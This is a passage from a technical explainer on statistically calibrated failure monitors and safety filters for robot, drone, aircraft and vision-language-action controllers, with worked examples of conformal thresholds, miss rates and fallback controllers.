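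For a controller that seldom fails, this makes a shortage of unsafe examples less serious. The smallest possible ε is 1/(N + 1), and the natural estimate of β is N/P, where P is the total number of runs watched. Their product is slightly less than 1/P. Someone who has watched 200 runs can therefore aim for a limit of about 0.5% on unwarned failures, whether 5 of the runs were unsafe or 50. With only 5, however, the estimate of β is rough, and Feldman and colleagues suggest that a more cautious estimate can replace it.

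### Learning from 25 crashes

Feldman and colleagues first tested the warnings on a simulated drone whose controller planned 20 steps ahead, carried out the first step and then planned again. The drone had to fly to the centre of a room past four obstacles that the planner had no information about. Its state was nine numbers giving position, orientation and velocity. The researchers repeated the flight from random starting points until they had 25 collisions. A collision ended the flight automatically, so this test did not depend on human judgement.

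Without warnings, the drone collided in 52% of flights. The researchers then set ε at 20% and ran 50 new flights with the warning system, and none ended in a collision. The guarantee allowed unwarned collisions in up to 10.4% of flights, or about five in 50. The warning system went off often, which was unavoidable because the controller was so poor.

A larger test repeated the procedure 20 times, with 25 new collisions each time and 500 test flights. On average, the share of flights that crashed without an alarm stayed within εβ over the whole range of targets. The score that used both safe and unsafe states gave fewer false alarms than the score based only on distance to unsafe states. A third score, based only on distance from safe states, did badly because a new flight could start far from every recorded safe one without being in danger.

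The researchers also trained three standard classifiers on the same flights: random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees; support vector machines, which separate safe from unsafe examples with a wide gap; and neural networks. They trained each with and without class balancing, which gives the safe and unsafe examples equal total weight. These classifiers have no built-in control over the miss rate, so the researchers also calibrated them by split conformal prediction, using 15 unsafe flights for training and 10 for calibration.

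The nearest-neighbour method gave fewer false alarms at a given miss rate than all the alternatives except the class-balanced random forest, which did about as well. The forest was trained on only 15 of the 25 unsafe flights, so holding out the other ten for calibration had little visible effect on the quality of its score. However, with only ten calibration flights, the lowest miss rate it can target is 1/11, or 9.1%, compared with 1/26, or 3.8%, when all 25 are available. The forest also has settings that somebody must choose, such as the depth of its trees, whereas the nearest-neighbour method needs no tuning. This evidence comes from a single simulated room, and it gives an engineer who can accept a 10% miss rate little reason to prefer one method over the other.

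### Warnings from a drone's camera

Flying a camera-driven drone through a gate was a harder test because each state was an image. Feldman and colleagues built the warning system from 30 of the 45 flights that their annotator had stopped and 100 of the 155 safe ones, all chosen at random, then tested it on the remaining 15 stopped flights and 55 safe ones. They did this 20 times.

The researchers compared four ways of compressing the images. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the patterns that vary most between images, and kernel PCA can also capture curved relationships. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. The researchers trained these three only on the safe flights. The fourth, CLIP, is a large network that others had already trained on images and text, and the researchers used it unchanged.

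The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four methods. Both forms of PCA gave fewer false alarms than the autoencoder or CLIP, and Feldman and colleagues suggest that larger models might do better with more data. Checking one image took between 0.4 and 24 milliseconds on average, depending on the method. The 20 tests are not fully independent because they all reuse the same 45 unsafe flights. Each test has 15 unsafe flights, so one extra miss raises its miss rate by 6.7 percentage points.

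The system can also convert the score to a p-value between 0 and 1 and display it. The p-value is the smallest ε at which the current state would not set off the alarm, so the alarm goes off whenever the p-value is above the chosen ε. In the factory example with the simple radius, a crossing at 20 metres is 4 metres from the nearest error state. It sets off the alarm at ε = 1/6, where r is 8, but not at ε = 1/3, where r is 3, so its p-value is 1/3. In one example flight through the gate, the p-value stayed low throughout, and in another it rose as the drone began to fly too high.

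The p-value shows only how the present state ranks among the recorded failures. It is not the probability that the run will become unsafe, because the calculation does not use the controller's failure rate.

### A quarter of a second's notice for test pilots

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly understood, and they need to know when to abort. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) adapt the nearest-neighbour method to warn pilots 0.25 seconds before a failure. They tested it on a simplified flight model from the US Air Force's test pilot school. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder for one second in each direction. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity.

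The researchers randomly varied the aircraft's unknown properties and simulated flights until 50 had become unsafe. They took an example from each unsafe flight, 0.25 seconds before the failure, to capture the approach to it. Each example combines the last three readings of six quantities, including the aircraft's rotation, sideways acceleration and control surface positions.

A linear model fitted to the safe flights uses these 18 numbers to predict the six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead. The nearest-neighbour score then compares the predicted state with the predictions for the stored safe and unsafe examples. The calibration also uses predictions, so it accounts for the linear model's errors. For example, if the model regularly predicts values that are too low, the stored examples shift in the same way as the new ones.

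The researchers built the system from ten separate data sets, each with 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 flights. They counted a miss whenever the alarm had not gone off at least 0.25 seconds before the failure, a stricter test than in the drone experiments. The average miss rate stayed below the target. The same method gave more false alarms without the prediction step, and it also worked poorly when PCA replaced the prediction. PCA keeps whatever varies most in the readings, which may not be what best predicts the next quarter of a second.

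Only one alternative gave fewer false alarms, and it used the predicted sideways acceleration as the danger score. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had defined unsafe flights by their sideways acceleration. When engineers know the limit and can check it in flight, they should directly calibrate the quantity it applies to. The nearest-neighbour score is meant for limits that they can check only afterwards, such as those that depend on a long structural calculation or a pilot's judgement, and this experiment did not test such a limit.

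A person also takes about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so a real pilot would probably need more warning. To give more warning, the researchers could store readings from further back, but they would then have to predict further ahead, and the larger errors would probably make the pilot abort more manoeuvres that would have ended safely.

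## What does a threshold set on successful runs guarantee?

Engineers need unsafe runs to limit the miss rate, and such runs are scarce for a vision-language-action model, which can attempt a new task whenever somebody types a new instruction. In *SAFE*, one of these models, π0, succeeded in 85% of 500 simulated runs across ten tasks, leaving only about seven failures per task. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) add in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that robots fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all.

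Developers often calibrate the threshold on successful runs alone. This limits how often the alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but it doesn't limit the share of failures the alarm misses.

### A limit on false alarms

The calculation is the conformal rule for unsafe runs with the ranks counted from the other end. The threshold is the k-th lowest peak danger score among M successful runs, where

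k = ⌈(1 − α)(M + 1)⌉

and α is the tolerated false alarm rate. If the successful runs are exchangeable and there are no ties, the next one sets off the alarm with probability at most α. The shelf robot had 161 safe runs. For α = 5%, k is 154, and the chance of a false alarm in the next safe run is 8/162, or 4.9%.

This calculation does not use the 39 unsafe runs. If the danger scores were random numbers, the alarm would still meet its 5% limit but miss about 95% of unsafe runs. If the scoring gave safer situations higher danger scores, the alarm could miss every unsafe run. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only successful runs and that a similar guarantee for failures would require failure data.

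*SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. As with the shelf robot, the probability that a run is failing, given an alarm, also depends on how often runs fail and what share of failures the alarm catches, so it is not the same as 1 − α.

### A successful run can still be unsafe

A run can count as a success even if the robot knocks over a glass while putting a plate on the table. With 50 successful runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the second-highest peak. If the two highest peaks come from runs with accidents of this kind, many similar accidents will not reach the threshold.

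Failed runs can also be harmless. *SAFE* tested π0 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks in which a run counts as a failure if time runs out. Annotators who reviewed the videos found that some of these timed-out runs looked fine until the end. The miss rates below therefore count all undetected task failures, whether or not they were dangerous.

### A threshold that changes during the run

Danger scores often change during a normal run. Römer and colleagues found that theirs were often lowest at the start. In one version of *SAFE*, the score is a running total, so it climbs even when the robot is doing well. A single threshold must allow for the high totals at the end of a successful run, so it is slow to catch a failure near the beginning.

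A functional conformal band solves this by giving each moment its own threshold while still limiting false alarms over the whole run. "Functional" means that the method treats each run's scores as one curve, a function of time. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Divide the successful runs into two groups and average the first group's scores at each moment t. Call this average μ(t).
2. For each run in the second group, find the largest excess over the average, which is the maximum of s(t) − μ(t) over the run.
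3. Sort these excesses and take the k-th lowest, q. The formula for k is the same as before, with M now the number of runs in the second group.
4. Set the threshold at h(t) = μ(t) + q.

For example, suppose the average scores at three moments are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the nine runs in the second group have largest excesses of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20. For α = 20%, k is 8 and q is 0.14, so the thresholds are 0.34, 0.54 and 0.44. A new run that scores 0.25, 0.45 and 0.50 sets off the alarm at the third moment, although a score of 0.50 would not have set it off at the second.

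A run reaches this moving threshold if and only if its largest excess is at least q. This reduces each run to one number, so the ranking argument works however strongly successive scores depend on each other. The runs used to compute the average must be separate from the runs measured against it, because runs tend to lie closer to an average they helped produce.

Engineers can also divide each excess by a scale that is larger when successful runs vary more, which widens the band there. Römer and colleagues measure departures from the average in both directions but use only the upper edge of the band. An unusually low score in a successful run can then raise the threshold. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the alarm becomes less sensitive.

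The nine runs in the example cannot support a false alarm limit below 10%. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their two real-robot tasks, which could support a limit no lower than 1/11, or about 9%, even if none of the runs were needed for the average. They still averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%. They also used the same runs to train one of their danger scores, but acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate data.

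### Fifty chances for a false alarm

It would be simpler to calibrate each moment separately, so that only 5% of successful runs exceed the threshold at that moment. But a successful run would then have a new chance of a false alarm at every step. Over 50 independent moments, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Successive scores from a real robot are usually similar, so the actual figure would be lower. It could be 5% or more, depending on how closely the scores are related, and calibrating each moment separately does not control for that.

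### Looking inside the controller

*SAFE* computes its danger score from the numbers in the last layer of a vision-language-action model, just before the model turns them into an action. In a plot of these numbers for the model π0-FAST, failed runs from different simulated tasks gathered in the same region, which suggested that a detector trained on some tasks might also recognise failures in others. The pattern was less tidy for OpenVLA, another model, and the plot for a real arm showed no clear separation between successful and failed runs.

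The small network that *SAFE* trains on successful and failed runs has two versions. One scores each moment between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, and the other has a memory of earlier moments. Both take less than a millisecond per step, so they barely slow the robot.

The researchers measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. They trained the detector on some tasks and held others back as new ones. For the version that adds up its scores, the results were:

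| Controller and setting | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73% | 73% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90% | 80% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 74% | 73% |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv simulator | 90% | 85% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 87% | 64% |

LIBERO-10 stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longer, and a detector that only counted time steps would look perfect. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest run.

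Across the four simulated settings, the average score for new tasks was 78%. The best alternative, which compares the distances to stored successes and failures much as Feldman and colleagues do, reached 74%, so the advantage is modest. On the real arm, with three of 13 tasks held back, the score for new tasks was not far above guessing.

A detector with an AUC of 78% can also miss most failures when false alarms must be rare. If the peak scores of successful and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would miss about 71% of failures. Real scores need not follow bell curves, so this figure is only illustrative.

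The band was calibrated on successful runs of familiar tasks and applied to new tasks, for which exchangeability may not hold. The false alarm rate stayed close to its target in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

Annotators marked when they would have taken over in each failed run. With α set at 15%, the detector often raised the alarm before that point. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. The robot had hardly done anything by then, so the score was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. Some of these early alarms may also have occurred because the threshold was too low, since this was one of the settings with too many false alarms.

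### An alarm that needs two signals

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, learns without any failed runs. It raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain at the same time. Römer and colleagues tested it on controllers trained by imitation for a single task, not on vision-language-action models.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs differ on a new kind of observation, and the size of the difference is the score.

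To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the controller generate between 30 and 256 plans for the same moment. It sorts the planned gripper positions into cells of a grid and calculates the entropy at each step of the plan:

−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of plans in a cell. The entropy is 0 if every plan falls into one cell and 1 if the plans split evenly between two. It doesn't matter how far apart the two cells are. This is useful when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, because the plans then form two distant groups even though each is perfectly sensible. A measure based on variance would treat that distance as uncertainty.

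FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent moments, so a brief oddity is less likely to cause an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both sums reach their thresholds, so its false alarm rate cannot exceed that of either score alone. But this requirement can make it miss a failure that one score alone would have detected.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, with 50 successful runs for each, and two real ones, with ten each. They compared three kinds of threshold:

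| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Average alarm time in detected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 16% | 28% | 47% of the maximum run length |
| One conformal threshold for the whole run | 13% | 41% | 45% |
| Separate threshold at each moment | 35% | 9% | 30% |

The first two false alarm rates are above the targets of 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to having deliberately changed the conditions in many of their test runs, for example by using blocks of a different size.

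Their main results use the separate thresholds, which the guarantee does not cover. They prefer these because the alarms come earlier and catch more failures. Balanced accuracy is 78% with either the separate thresholds or the band, but the separate thresholds produce twice as many false alarms and a third as many misses as the band.

If one signal is enough to raise an alarm, the band misses 2% of failures but interrupts 82% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest this option for robots whose failures could hurt people or damage expensive equipment, but they recommend combining it with a single threshold for the whole run. That combination misses 7% of failures and interrupts 57% of successful runs.

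The averages combine tasks with very different results. With separate thresholds, FIPER missed 25% of failures when a robot sorted blocks, but none when a robot pushed a chair under a table or folded a rope into a pretzel. The chair and pretzel tasks had only 20 test runs each, yet each counts as much in the average as a simulated task with 800. On the three simulated tasks alone, FIPER missed 14% of failures and gave false alarms in 46% of successful runs. The researchers also chose the threshold type and window length by their performance on these tests, so the results may be a little better than they would be on new runs.

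### Marking when a run goes wrong

Because *SAFE* has only one label per run, it trains its detector as if every moment of a failed run were a failure. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this teaches the detector to confuse normal behaviour with failure. Its annotators instead went through runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. If the robot recovered and succeeded, they marked the recovery too, so a successful run could contain a stretch labelled as failing.

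Such labels take a lot of work, so FailureSpot first trains its detector on rough labels that a program calculates from the size of the robot's planned movements and how much each new plan differs from the previous one. The partly trained detector then selects the runs where its predictions are least certain, and people label only those. The paper gives the number of these runs both as 15% of the training runs and as 15% of all runs on familiar tasks, which would be about 14 or 22 runs.

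Ma and colleagues retrained *SAFE* on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested both methods on the other seven. *SAFE*'s own experiments used seven tasks for training and three for testing, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The table gives the AUC on new tasks for the better version of each method, for telling failed runs from successful ones and failing moments from normal ones:

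| Controller | *SAFE*, runs | FailureSpot, runs | *SAFE*, moments | FailureSpot, moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 68% | 82% | 77% | 91% |
| π0-FAST | 73% | 83% | 82% | 86% |
| OpenVLA | 57% | 56% | 68% | 67% |

FailureSpot improves on *SAFE* for π0 and π0-FAST but not for OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

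The choice of runs to label also mattered. For π0, labelling randomly chosen runs gave an AUC of 78% for moments in new tasks, compared with 91% when the detector chose the runs. When trained only on the rough labels, one version of the π0 detector had an AUC of 30% for runs of new tasks, so successful runs usually scored higher than failed ones. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans agree with each other even though it makes no progress. Assuming the same bell curves as before, a threshold that kept this detector's false alarms at 5% would miss about 99% of failures.

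FailureSpot also sets its band on successful runs. At the setting with the highest balanced accuracy for individual moments, its alarms came, on average, before annotators marked the start of the failure, though some may have come later.

### Judging an action before the robot takes it

A robot may look fine just before it makes a bad move, so *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores both the current camera image and the controller's proposed actions. Its system, ReAP, first trains a detector that compresses the image into a latent state and uses that state to estimate the risk of failure. A second network predicts the latent state after the proposed actions, and the same detector scores that prediction.

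ReAP needs only one label per run. For a failed run, it raises the target score evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This is crude, since a robot can fail suddenly, but it avoids labelling the opening moments as full failures.

The alarm goes off if either the current risk or the predicted risk reaches its threshold. Liu and colleagues calibrate the two thresholds separately on successful runs. If each has a false alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate can be as high as 2α, because the false alarms may occur in different runs. To keep the combined rate to at most 5%, engineers could calibrate each threshold at 2.5%.

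The ReAP experiments report balanced accuracy B, the average alarm time D as a fraction of the run (counting a missed failure as 1), and a time-weighted accuracy W that gives more credit for early detection. From these, it is possible to work out the false alarm rate F and the miss rate:

F = 2 − D − 2W

miss rate = 2 − 2B − F

For ReAP with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, B is 0.770, D is 0.326 and W is 0.701, so the false alarm rate is about 27% and the miss rate about 19%. The same calculation for the other monitors gives:

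| Monitor | OpenVLA: misses | OpenVLA: false alarms | π0: misses | π0: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, adding up scores | 51% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| FIPER | 31% | 7% | 15% | 12% |
| ReAP | 19% | 27% | 23% | 5% |

With OpenVLA, ReAP catches many more failures than *SAFE* and catches them earlier, on average 33% of the way through the run compared with 64%. It also causes more than twice as many false alarms. Without the predicted risk, ReAP would miss about 30% of failures and give false alarms in 21% of successful runs, so predicting the outcome of the action helps to catch failures. With π0, ReAP gives fewer false alarms than *SAFE* but misses more failures, and its average alarm comes slightly later. Whether ReAP is better with π0 depends on how much a needless interruption matters.

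### How many failures got through

The figures in the last table are averages over five calibration targets from 5% to 25%, whose mean is 15%. At these targets, the miss rate ranged from 15% to 51%. For *SAFE*, it was 16% with one controller and 51% with the other, although the false alarm rate hardly changed. An engineer who knew only that the false alarm rate was close to its target could not have told these two cases apart.

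In Römer and colleagues' experiments, the two thresholds designed to limit false alarms missed 28% and 41% of failures. Only the separate thresholds reduced misses to 9%, a test result with no guarantee for new runs. *SAFE* warns that a missed failure can be far more catastrophic than a false alarm, but its band limits only false alarms.

*SAFE*, FailureSpot and ReAP all train on failed runs, so some of those runs could be set aside to calibrate the miss rate instead. *SAFE*'s real-arm experiments included 300 failed runs on the ten familiar tasks. Setting aside 59 of them would be enough for 95% confidence that a threshold misses at most 5% of failures on a similar mix of tasks. Calibrating FIPER this way would first require collecting failed runs.

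If misses were limited this way, the false alarm rate would depend on how well the score separates failures from successes. If *SAFE*'s scores for successful and failed runs on a real robot arm followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that missed 5% of failures would interrupt about 53% of successful runs on familiar tasks and 87% on new ones.

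## What changes when crossing the threshold overrides the controller?

If crossing the threshold only triggers a warning, the robot acts as it did in the calibration runs until the alarm goes off, so it should fail in the same places and about as often. A constraint changes the robot's behaviour earlier, by keeping it out of some states and so sending it into others, where its failures may be very different from the ones the engineers used to set the threshold. Retraining the controller can cause the same problem.

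Suppose the engineers with the shelf robot turn their alarm into a constraint, so that the robot must avoid every state that scores at or above the threshold. In the 200 recorded runs, the alarm caught 38 of the 39 unsafe runs. Under the constraint, the robot takes a different path in each of those 38. If 12 of the new paths clip a shelf just outside the flagged region, 13 of the 200 runs are unsafe, including the one the alarm missed. The engineers might have expected only that one. Because the robot never enters the flagged region, the region misses all 13 failures, even though its expected miss rate as an alarm was 5%.

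### What to do with 25 crashes

Feldman and colleagues measured this effect on their simulated drone, which collided with unseen obstacles in 52% of its flights. They recorded 25 collisions, built the flagged region with a target miss rate of 10%, and compared four ways to make the drone safer.

The paper's own method uses a fallback controller. The program checks the drone's whole 20-step plan for states in the flagged region. If it finds one, it searches the recorded safe runs that never entered the region for the one that passes closest to the drone's current state. The fallback controller steers towards that run and then along it, while avoiding the flagged region. The original controller takes over again when the drone is close to the recorded run and the predicted moment of danger has passed, or when a time limit runs out.

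Two of the alternatives have no fallback controller and instead add the flagged region to the original planner as an obstacle. One uses a penalty so large that it acts as a hard constraint. The other uses a tenth of that penalty, which makes the constraint soft. The last alternative is a risk critic, a neural network that estimates the risk of failure for each state and action. When the estimate exceeds 10%, a recovery controller searches for the actions with the lowest estimated risk.

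| Controller | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Fallback towards recorded safe runs | 14% |
| Flagged region as a hard constraint | 32% |
| Flagged region as a soft constraint | 30% |
| Learned risk critic | 50% |

With either constraint, the drone sometimes curved away from an obstacle, but the remaining collisions clustered at the obstacles' corners. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the states the drone visits. A planner that always avoids the flagged region produces new failures outside it. With the fallback, the drone follows its original controller until the alarm goes off, so the alarm still applies to the behaviour it was calibrated on. After the alarm, the drone heads for places where it has already flown safely.

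The critic hardly reduced collisions, even though the risk it estimated stayed low during the flights. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recovery controller chose actions unlike any in the data, for which the network's low estimates were unreliable. The method's inventors trained their critic on several hundred error states and kept improving it as the robot practised, so this result shows only that the method does badly when the critic is trained on 25 crashes and doesn't improve through practice.

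Each figure for a modified controller comes from 50 flights, with 7 collisions for the fallback and 16 for the hard constraint. A larger test makes chance an unlikely explanation for this difference. For each of ten miss targets, it ran 500 flights per method, spread over 20 sets of training data. Stricter targets steadily reduced the fallback's collisions but made little or no difference to the other methods.

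### The part of the error rate that calibration leaves open

With a fallback, a run can fail in two ways:

P(failure) = P(failure without an alarm) + P(alarm) × P(failure | alarm)

Calibration limits the first term to εβ, the target miss rate ε times the original controller's failure rate β. For the drone, that is 0.10 × 0.52, or 5.2%. The second term depends on how well the fallback controller flies, which calibration does not measure. If the alarm went off in 80% of flights and the fallback failed in 10% of those, the second term would add 8 percentage points.

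Feldman and colleagues assume that the second term is small and call the resulting limit of εβ a heuristic. In the larger test, the collision rate was close to εβ. In the 50 flights above, it was 14%, well over 5.2%, so either this calibration produced an unusually poor threshold or several collisions happened after the fallback had taken over. The fallback may also return control in a state that the original controller would never have reached on its own, and the calibration runs provide little evidence about what happens next.

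The researchers also tested the fallback on a real drone. They began with a controller that made some effort to avoid obstacles, because one that ignored them nearly always crashed and left no safe runs to steer towards. One author watched 100 flights in a photorealistic simulation of the test room and stopped the 52 in which the drone passed too low over a table or tried to go under it, went through a ladder, or came too close to a gate. To reduce failures from 52% to 5%, the researchers set ε to 0.05/0.52, or 9.6%.

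The drone then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher over the table, no longer got stuck near the gate and did not go through the ladder. In simulation, the modified controller kept the p-value (a measure of how closely the present state resembles recorded failures) below the 9.6% alarm level. On the real drone, the p-value occasionally rose above that level, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulated and the real drone. Thirty flights are too few to confirm the 5% target, because even if an observer had judged all of them safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

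### From a failure score to a value function

Feldman and colleagues could check a plan, but many safety filters rely on a learned value function to look ahead. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate AnySafe's threshold on the similarity score F but apply it to the value function D.

With an exact value function, this would not weaken the guarantee. D is never lower than F, so a filter based on D would flag every state that the similarity score flags, and some earlier ones too.

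However, a learned value function can return a value that is too low. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the similarity score for a state is 0.82. The value should be at least 0.82, but if the network returns 0.74, the filter lets the robot continue. The filter also evaluates the state that the world model predicts for the next step, so an error in that prediction can have the same effect. Agrawal and colleagues accept this risk, which lets users recalibrate the threshold without retraining the filter.

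Engineers could look for some of these errors without new labels by checking stored images for cases where the learned D is lower than F. Each such case is certainly a mistake. Finding none would be only weak reassurance, because D could still be wrong about what happens later.

### Calibrating against what the fallback achieves

Even an exact value function describes the best possible escape, and the robot's actual fallback controller may do worse. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) therefore compares the predicted danger with the danger that results when the fallback takes over.

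They begin by simulating runs in which the filter steps in whenever the predicted danger at the next state is zero or more. From each run they take one state at random, since states from the same run depend on each other. They then let the fallback drive on from that state for up to 200 steps and calculate the danger value it actually achieves. The shortfall is

max(0, achieved danger − predicted danger)

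so it is zero if the fallback does as well as predicted or better. Conformal prediction gives a correction q that the next shortfall should exceed with probability at most α. With 10,000 states and α = 6%, q is the 9,401st smallest shortfall. The calibrated filter adds q to every prediction, so it now steps in when the predicted danger reaches −q.

This procedure requires a model of the robot that can predict the next state and simulate the fallback, and a formula for failure, here based on the distance to other cars and to the edges of the road. The guarantee applies to a single state, not to all 200 steps of a run, and it assumes that the states encountered during deployment are exchangeable with the calibration states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false. The calibration states come from a filter that overrides the controller at a threshold of zero, while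 the deployed filter overrides it earlier and so leads the car into different states.

They tested the method on a simulated car that had to overtake another car without hitting an oncoming one. The original controller made no attempt to avoid either car, and 46% of its runs ended in a collision or off the road. The researchers trained five value functions, each with its own fallback controller, which differed only in their random starting points. The results with α = 6% come from 50 runs each:

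| Value function | Correction q | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |

All five filters made the car safer, but those that made larger corrections had more violations. Lowering α, which makes a filter step in earlier, did not steadily reduce violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that 50 runs may be too few to show a trend, and that early switching puts the fallback in situations unlike most of its training data. That data came mostly from moments when the original controller was heading into danger, so it included few examples of taking over while the other cars were still far away.

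The pattern in the table could also have a simpler explanation. A large q means that the fallback often does worse than predicted, so a poor fallback would produce both a large correction and many violations. Whichever explanation is right, engineers who see a large correction should test the fallback before relying on the extra caution.

The researchers also combined the five filters into a system that overrides the original controller only when all five predict danger, and then uses the fallback with the lowest corrected danger. This system had violations in 4% of runs if it could change fallbacks at every step and in 6% if it kept the same one until the danger had passed. These rates are close to the best single filter's, and combining the filters protects against accidentally choosing the worst one. But a dangerous action gets through if even one filter wrongly predicts safety, so the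 6% limit on each filter's error rate does not apply to the combined system. If the five filters made their mistakes at different times, the combined error rate for a single state could be as high as 30%.

To account for the change in states visited, Tabbara and colleagues add a second stage. They freeze the complete system, including the calibrated filter, run it N times from starting conditions like those in service, and count the k runs with a violation. They describe the probability of a safe run by a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, whose lower 5% point is the standard binomial confidence limit. For example, two violations in 50 runs give 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 12%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 5% would take 59 runs without a violation, the same number as for a 5% miss rate.

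This test is the most direct evidence of the system's safety because it includes errors in the score, the value function and the fallback together. It has to use different runs from those engineers used to pick the best of the five filters. Some test runs may end in an accident, so a simulator is often the only practical option.

### A threshold that moves during the run

A fixed correction can become wrong if conditions change. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proposes ACoFi, a filter that keeps adjusting its correction while the robot runs.

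Before each action, the value function predicts its danger. After the action, the robot sees a new image, and the program uses it to calculate an updated danger for the same action. The shortfall is the amount by which the updated danger exceeds the prediction, or zero if it doesn't. The program keeps a sorted list of past shortfalls and uses their (1 − αₜ) quantile as the correction qₜ. If the new shortfall is larger than qₜ, the program counts an error. It then updates αₜ:

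αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the error rate the user will tolerate, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The filter overrides the original controller when the predicted danger comes too close to zero. With a safety margin of 0.1 and a discount close to 1, the threshold is about −0.1 − qₜ, so a larger correction qₜ makes the filter intervene earlier.

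Suppose α and the starting value of αₜ are both 10%, λ is 0.05 and the list contains 99 shortfalls. The correction is then the 90th smallest shortfall. An error lowers αₜ to 5.5%, which moves the correction up to the 95th smallest. A second error in a row lowers αₜ to 1%, which moves the correction to the largest (ignoring the few entries added in the meantime). After a third, αₜ is negative and the correction becomes infinite, so the fallback takes over regardless of what the value function predicts. Each step without an error raises αₜ by 0.5 percentage points, so undoing one error takes nine such steps.

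The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If E is the number of errors in T steps, then

E = αT + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / λ

When αₜ is negative, the correction is infinite and no error can occur, so αₜ never falls below −λ. This limits the number of errors in T steps to at most αT + (α₁ + λ)/λ. In the example, the limit is 0.1T + 3, or at most 103 errors in 1,000 steps. It holds for any sequence of states, exchangeable or not, which makes it attractive for a filter that changes where the robot goes.

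It is still much weaker than a guarantee for each run, because one bad step can cause a crash and the 103 permitted errors could all occur as the robot passes an obstacle. Huriot and colleagues call the limit a soft safety guarantee. They also state it as a share of only the steps taken by the original controller, which is a stronger claim than the bound on all steps above. If the fallback controlled 800 of the 1,000 steps, the bound on all steps would still allow about half of the other 200 to be errors.

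Another weakness is that the same value function produces both the prediction and the updated danger. If the network misses an obstacle both before and after an action, the two numbers agree and ACoFi counts no error, even as the robot drives into the obstacle. ACoFi detects inconsistencies in the value function's estimates, which Huriot and colleagues expect to accompany real changes in safety. It also decides when to use the fallback controller but does not certify that controller.

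Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold in two simulations, one of a car steering by camera past two obstacles to a goal and one of a driving task from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. ACoFi had fewer safety violations and higher learned safety values, especially in situations unlike the training data. The reduction in violations is more convincing, because the safety values come from the same kind of network that operates the filter. Huriot and colleagues also suggest keeping the adjusted threshold from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones with the same source of error.

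### Room for error in the plan

A planner can also respect a learned constraint from the start, with no separate filter to override it. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that plan from camera images inside a world model. The planner can break the constraint for two reasons. In one task, two robot arms move a rope over a bump on a table. If the learned constraint classifies a picture of the rope touching the bump as safe, the planner may aim for that position. If the constraint is right but the world model wrongly predicts how the rope will move, the real rope hits the bump even though the plan clears it. More labelled pictures would help with the first error, and more recordings of the rope in motion would help with the second.

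Nath and colleagues allow for each error separately. For the learned constraint, they sample positions of the robot and objects, label each one safe or violating with a rule in the simulator, and train a small network on the resulting images. In the danger-score convention, the network should give violating images a positive score. The researchers then measure how far below zero the network scores each violating image held out of training, counting zero for those it gets right. The margin η is the conformal quantile of these numbers, and the planner treats a state as safe only if its danger score is −η or lower.

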